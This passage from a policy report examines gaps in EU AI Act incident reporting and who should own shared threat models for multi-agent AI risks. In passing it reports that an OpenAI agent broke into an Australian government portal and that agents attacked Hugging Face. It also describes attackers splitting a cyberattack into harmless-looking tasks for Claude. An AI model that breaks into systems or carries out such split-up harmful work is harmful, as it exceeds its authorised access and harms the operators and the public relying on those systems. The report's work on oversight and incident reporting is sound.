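The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. In response, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argued that the draft assumes one system causes each incident through a single event. The paper cites the German petrol stations and the Flash Crash, where no provider could have identified its own system as the cause.

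Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided their work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to Claude one at a time. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident under the draft guidance. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover harm that builds up across several systems and events. They also want a formal way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report such harm, because the provider may be the last to notice it.

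The draft partly supports their criticism. The European Commission (2025) describes an incident as a deviation from planned performance. The payment agents in the late-payment squeeze perform as planned, so by this description there would be no incident to report even after 2,000 suppliers had gone bankrupt. A definition quoted in the draft also refers to infringements "committed by the same operator, in at least three Member States". That wording would not cover 10,000 companies that each pay a little later, because each company is a separate operator.

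The Act can be read more broadly than its critics suggest. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, and "indirectly" could include harm that passes through other companies' systems. The manufacturer's forecasting agent misread a chart and three other agents acted on the mistake, so a regulator could reasonably trace the result back to the first agent. This reading would help with cascades, but not with harm that involves no malfunction.

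The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to this criticism. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the Commission to publish final guidance after the consultation closed in November 2025, and expected that guidance to apply from 2 August 2026.

Another gap is that the Act, as the draft confirms, requires reports only of serious incidents. The morning when 300 payment agents stopped would probably not count as serious, although it was the best available evidence that the agents could fail together. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from near misses, but AI regulators will have to rely on voluntary reports of them.

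Even large incidents may fall outside the reporting rules. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required such a report, but warn that it may not require one for future incidents.

#### How long a report can take

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents that the government released in November.

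| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia. | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach. | 92 |

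A legal deadline could have shortened only part of this delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI had reported the breach two days after 12 August, Services Australia would have known 27 days sooner, but still 56 days after the event. According to the Code's preamble, the information needed to understand an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time the developer becomes aware of the incident. Developers therefore need to keep records before anything goes wrong.

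The warning also took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office, so faster reports from companies would not be enough unless governments also handled them faster. One case cannot show how long such delays usually last, but this one makes the three-month delay in the trigger calculation look realistic. A cascade among payment agents could be over in a week, well within that delay.

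*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. They rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information as the most effective, with 70–91% agreeing that these would work, depending on the type of risk. The survey recorded opinions from before such rules were in force and did not measure what reporting has prevented.

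### Who should own a shared threat model?

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must clearly assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within its organisation: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, somebody supervises the work, somebody answers for each risk, somebody tracks it, and somebody else checks that the others have done their jobs. The developer must also give these people enough money, staff and information.

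Nobody has any of these four responsibilities for the payment agents of 10,000 companies. The developers, the sector's regulator or a new central body could take them on.

#### Leaving it with developers

Developers have the money, know their models best, can test them before release, and can change a model for all its users at once. Some experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought developers should have to produce at least the basic risk models, which outside evaluators would then check and extend.

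But developers know little about what happens after a sale. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, follow an AI system from its developer, through the firms that adapt it, to the company that uses it. That company knows what job the system will do, which the developer does not. But it may never hear about the weaknesses the developer knows of, because firms keep them confidential or do not know about them themselves. Some risks arise only from combining several firms' technology, and these may stay hidden until the system is in use.

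Reed and colleagues therefore suggest sharing responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew and could have prevented, while the user remains primarily responsible. This would give firms more reason to pass on what they know, but it would not reveal a danger that depends on a competitor's customers, because no firm in the chain has information about those customers.

Developers also have a commercial reason to describe their risks as small. If a developer reported that 40% of companies depended on its model, regulators might respond with a rule that made some of those companies stop using it.

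#### Giving it to sector regulators

An electricity regulator knows how large the grid's reserve is and understands why 4,000 megawatts of sudden demand is dangerous. It could ask all 40 trading companies how many batteries they control, and it can usually require answers. A financial supervisor could add a question about AI to the stress tests that banks already take. This would be the quickest way to start on most of the threats in the payments table.

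The weakness of this approach is that companies in different sectors use the same models and emergency services. Suppose payment companies, pharmacies and electricity traders each plan to call the same IT contractor if their AI systems fail. The contractor can help 1,000 companies a day, and each sector's regulator has checked that no more than 800 of its own companies would need help in a day. If one bad update hits all three sectors, up to 2,400 companies could call on the same morning, even though every regulator had done its job properly.

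Regulators would also have to ask the same few developers for similar information, and each regulator would need its own AI specialists, who are hard to find. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They warned that the Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier AI developments.

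#### Creating a body that sees the whole population

A central body could combine the answers from every sector. Workshop participants discussed several existing bodies it might resemble. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change brings together results from many independent climate models. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects safety reports for an industry whose companies had been reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. Other industries have centres where companies exchange warnings about security threats.

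Each has drawbacks. Jackson and colleagues note that the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to political pressure and led it to understate how quickly the climate was changing. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. A smaller body of specialists could act faster, but companies and the public might trust it less, and it might struggle to get the information it needs.

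Confidentiality is a more practical difficulty. A database of which companies rely on which model would be valuable to competitors and even more so to attackers, who could use it to choose the model whose failure would do the most damage. The workshop's participants favoured giving different groups different levels of detail. In the payments example, the public might learn that one model serves more than a third of companies, regulators might learn which model it is, and only a small technical team would see the companies' names. Participants also suggested legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before they have a solution, because without it their lawyers may advise them to say nothing.

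The amount of work depends largely on whom the body asks. If each of the 10,000 companies spent one working day a year on a report, that would add up to about 45 full-time jobs. If ten firms sold all the payment agents, and each spent ten days counting how many customers use each model, the total would be only 100 days. The sellers cannot say how long the furniture maker's clerks would need to pay bills by hand, but the body could ask a few hundred companies about that instead of all 10,000.

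The three arrangements can work together. Developers could report usage and errors, sector regulators could run drills and stress tests, and a central body could look for models and emergency services that several sectors share. Jackson and colleagues say that an organisation that helps a developer with its risk model should not later audit it. The central body could therefore either check the regulators' threat models or help to write them, and another organisation would have to do the other task.

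Deciding who may act on the results is harder. Suppose the reports show that 32% of companies now use the same payment model. Somebody would have to stop more companies from adopting it, or pay some of them to choose another. Each company would have a fair objection, because the popular model may well be the most accurate available, and one company's choice adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to that share.
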